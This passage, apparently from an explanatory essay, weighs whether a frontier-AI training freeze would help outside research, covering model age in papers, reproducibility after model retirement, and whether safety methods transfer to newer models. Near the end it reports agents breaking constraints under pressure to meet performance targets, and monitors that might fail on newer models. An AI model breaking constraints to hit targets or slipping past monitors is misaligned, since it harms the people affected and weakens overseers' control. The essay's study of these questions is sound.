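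## Does a model that stays the same serve outside research better?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 on November 9. A researcher who began a nine-month study of Fable 5 on the day it was released would finish in March 2027, four months after Fable 5.2 came out. If frontier training had stopped in June, Fable 5 would still be a frontier model when the study ended.

A freeze would keep many findings current for longer. It would help less with repeating old experiments, because that requires the exact version of the model originally used. It would also stop researchers from checking whether a safety method works on models more capable than today's.

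### How old are the models in published papers?

Most published work is further behind than the Fable example. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated large language models. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. Among publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

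Slow journals explain only part of this. Where dates were available, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Preprints, which authors post without waiting for a journal, tested models that were a median of 218 days old. Much of the delay comes from choosing a model, running the study and writing it up, or from earlier rejections. Faster peer review wouldn't shorten that part of the delay, but under a freeze the results wouldn't go out of date in the meantime.

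A model's age in days would also become a poor guide to whether it is outdated. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) points out that a model family with no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter. Late in a two-year freeze, researchers might be testing a two-year-old model that was still the best available.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the gap in capability instead. They used Epoch AI's index to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. The 10.45-point figure may be too high, because they had to estimate most of the testing dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a testing date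 and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

Some of this gap would remain even if frontier training stopped. Researchers sometimes test a cheaper model when a better one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Many also don't report important settings. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

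Researchers have also had less time to build on what they learn about each model. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Scientific use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, while use of 2023 models peaked after a year and a half. The period in which use stayed above half its peak shrank by 23% with each later release year. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are, but the trend held when the analysis included only models above a minimum age. A freeze would probably lengthen these periods for the best models, though new small models could still replace older ones.

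### Why researchers can't repeat old experiments

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce any of them. One study had reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time. In fifteen reruns, the rate was between about 46% and 55%. The original paper hadn't specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so a change of version may explain some of the drop.

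Another study found that adding certain information about a program to the prompt helped a model summarize the code. Most of its experiments used a version of Codex that OpenAI later withdrew. When Angermeir and colleagues tried the technique on a version of GPT-3.5 that was still available, part of the conclusion reversed. The technique helped slightly with Java, but with Python and PHP it did worse than a simpler method.

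Missing or inadequate code and data were a more common problem than withdrawn models, and a freeze can't make researchers share their materials. Withdrawn models affected at least four of the 18 studies, while 50 of a wider set of 85 articles had published no code or data, or too little to use.

Still, many papers depend on models that their developers have shut down or soon will. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, found 20,575 language-technology papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, developers had shut down at least one of the models used in 34.3% of these papers. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot, a dated version that the developer is supposed to leave unchanged.

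Many biomedical papers use models that are retired soon after publication. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of specific models. Only 3% involved a model already retired at publication, but the share rose to 42% when they included retirements within the next two years. Retirement dates can also affect when replication teams run their experiments. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) ran all its Claude 3.5 Sonnet experiments before Anthropic's retirement deadline for that model.

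Even open models can disappear from the services that host them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Sarkar had saved most of the raw outputs, so researchers could still reanalyze the results, but they could not rerun the study.

Sarkar also found that an unchanged model doesn't always give the same answer. Sarkar repeatedly asked each model to list the rules and conditions in the same prompt, then compared the lists. On average, two lists shared 39% of their items for the least consistent model and 96% for the most consistent. Keeping a version available lets another team repeat the test often enough to measure this variation, though it won't remove it.

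### Same version or same frontier?

A claim about one model and a claim about the best AI go out of date for different reasons. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) contrasts a sentence about how GPT-4o performed in September 2024 with one that gives the same score for "large language models." The first stays true after a better model arrives, but the second may not.

| What a researcher wants | Needs the same version? | Needs the same frontier? |
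|---|---|---|
| To repeat an experiment exactly | Yes | No |
| To track one model's behavior over several months | Yes | No |
| To say what the best AI can and can't do | No, if any replacement is equally capable | Yes |
| To keep a ranking of the best models current | Yes, for the models ranked | Yes |
| To learn how people or institutions respond to AI | Helpful | Helpful, but such findings often last longer |

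A freeze guarantees only that the frontier stays the same. A company could still retire an older version or change the software around a model. When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter safeguard classifier, someone who repeated their June prompts might have received more of the answers from Opus 4.8, even if Fable 5 itself hadn't changed. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that most developers didn't explain clearly enough which version they were serving or which filters they had added.

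Downloaded weights solve the version problem without any freeze. But they can't keep a result current if developers go on releasing better models.

Claims about what the best AI can't do might go out of date even in a freeze, because cheaper chips would let people give a model more attempts. A study might correctly report that Fable 5.2 failed a task, and a year later someone might get the model to do it with better tools and 50 times as many attempts.

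However, tests of the best models would probably stay useful for longer, because developers couldn't train a more capable model on the questions, though smaller models could still learn the answers.

### Would safety researchers run out of things to learn?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on models at GPT-4's level or below. Engineers improve complex systems by trying them and correcting what goes wrong. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already so well aligned that it was hard to imagine a substantial improvement, so a pause at that level would have left researchers with little to correct.

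Belrose also cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of natural experiment. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, debated philosophy and sometimes ran toy experiments. Belrose considered most of the results poor and expected a pause to bring another "winter".

Amodei shares some of Belrose's doubts about a pause in 2023 but thinks today's models are far more instructive. Amodei believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gained even a year or two before models reached critical capability levels and companies used that time for alignment.

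The Hugging Face break-in and the cases in METR's Frontier Risk Report support Amodei on this point. Researchers can study why such incidents happen, build ways to detect them and test whether a fix works. If training stopped at this level, they would have far more to study than the theorists of the 2010s had.

Amodei wants slower progress, which would give researchers more time with each model and still give them stronger ones to test their methods on. A freeze would give them only the extra time, so his argument doesn't support one. Belrose also warned that governments might require approval for safety research during a pause, and researchers who waited months for permission would lose some of the extra time.

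### Would a safety method work on the next model?

Two participants in an online debate about pauses disagreed over whether safety research needs the newest models. One argued that researchers must test their methods on each new generation, or they might be like engineers trying to make a modern airliner's jet engines more reliable with only Second World War propeller planes to work on. This participant supposed that a method had a 25% chance of failing with each new generation, and concluded that not testing it would cut the research's expected value by 25%.

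The calculation treats a method that works as worth some amount *V* and a method that fails as worth nothing:

0.75 × *V* + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75*V*

The 25% is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured, and the result depends on several assumptions. Testing recovers the whole loss only if researchers can fix every failure they find without spending time or money. If they can fix half, tested work is worth 0.75*V* + 0.25 × 0.5*V* = 0.875*V*, so testing recovers half the loss.

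The calculation also leaves out the harm from trusting a method that doesn't work. If that harm were as large as the benefit of a working method, the expected value of untested work would be 0.75*V* − 0.25*V* = 0.5*V*. The losses would accumulate over several untested generations. If each generation carried the same independent 25% risk of failure, a method would have a 42% chance of still working after three.

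The other participant doubted that work could last if it had to be checked again on every generation of models. They thought a pause should be spent looking for methods that carry over to much stronger models. They would accept ongoing testing and repair if there were good reason to expect the chance of failure to fall toward zero. They also considered experiments on smaller models an essential test of any method meant for larger ones.

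Some evidence suggests that methods developed on older models don't automatically work on newer ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) examined models trained to grade other models' answers. Most judges trained on older models' answers had trouble grading newer models' answers, while grading older models' answers was relatively easy. A monitor trained to spot bad behavior in today's models might have a similar weakness.

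Larger models can also be more or less safe than smaller ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In 12.5% of cases, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models behaved unsafely where the smaller one had been safe. In 16.2% of cases, the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba was safe where the smaller was unsafe, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%. So researchers couldn't assume that a more capable successor would be safer or that it would be more dangerous.

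Researchers could run more experiments like these during a freeze. For example, they could develop a monitor using only models from 2025, then test whether it worked on Fable 5.2. Companies would have to keep the older models available, or researchers would have to use open-weight ones. These experiments would show how well methods had carried over in the past, but the next generation might differ in a way that earlier ones didn't.

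That uncertainty would matter most when the freeze ended. Until then, a method that worked on the best models would cover every model in use. Afterward, researchers could resume testing on each new generation if developers restarted gradually. Belrose feared an abrupt restart, because chips would keep improving during a pause. He cited a doubling of computing power per dollar every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 1.7 times as much computing power after two years and 16 times as much after ten. Hardware alone would therefore cause a fairly modest jump after a two-year freeze, although better training methods could enlarge it.

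Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and thinks many years are needed. If Lifland is right, researchers could learn a lot about current models during a short freeze and still not solve that problem.

### When the same access is worth more

A freeze could make access more valuable without giving anyone more of it. Suppose a researcher with an API key and a $1,000 credit starts a nine-month study on the day a two-year freeze begins, and a journal then takes four and a half months to publish it. The article would describe a frontier model for the remaining ten and a half months of the freeze, and a preprint posted when the study ended would do so for 15 months. If a better model came out every five months instead, a researcher with the same access would publish a journal article about a model already two releases behind.

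Slow studies would gain the most from a model that stays the same. A company team that can test a model and publish within weeks already reports on something close to the frontier, while a clinical trial or doctoral thesis can outlast several generations of models. The benefit would be largest for a long trial of how accurately the best model diagnoses patients, since a new release could otherwise outdate the results before the trial ended. It would be smaller for research on topics such as how much students trust a chatbot, because those findings may hold up after the model changes.
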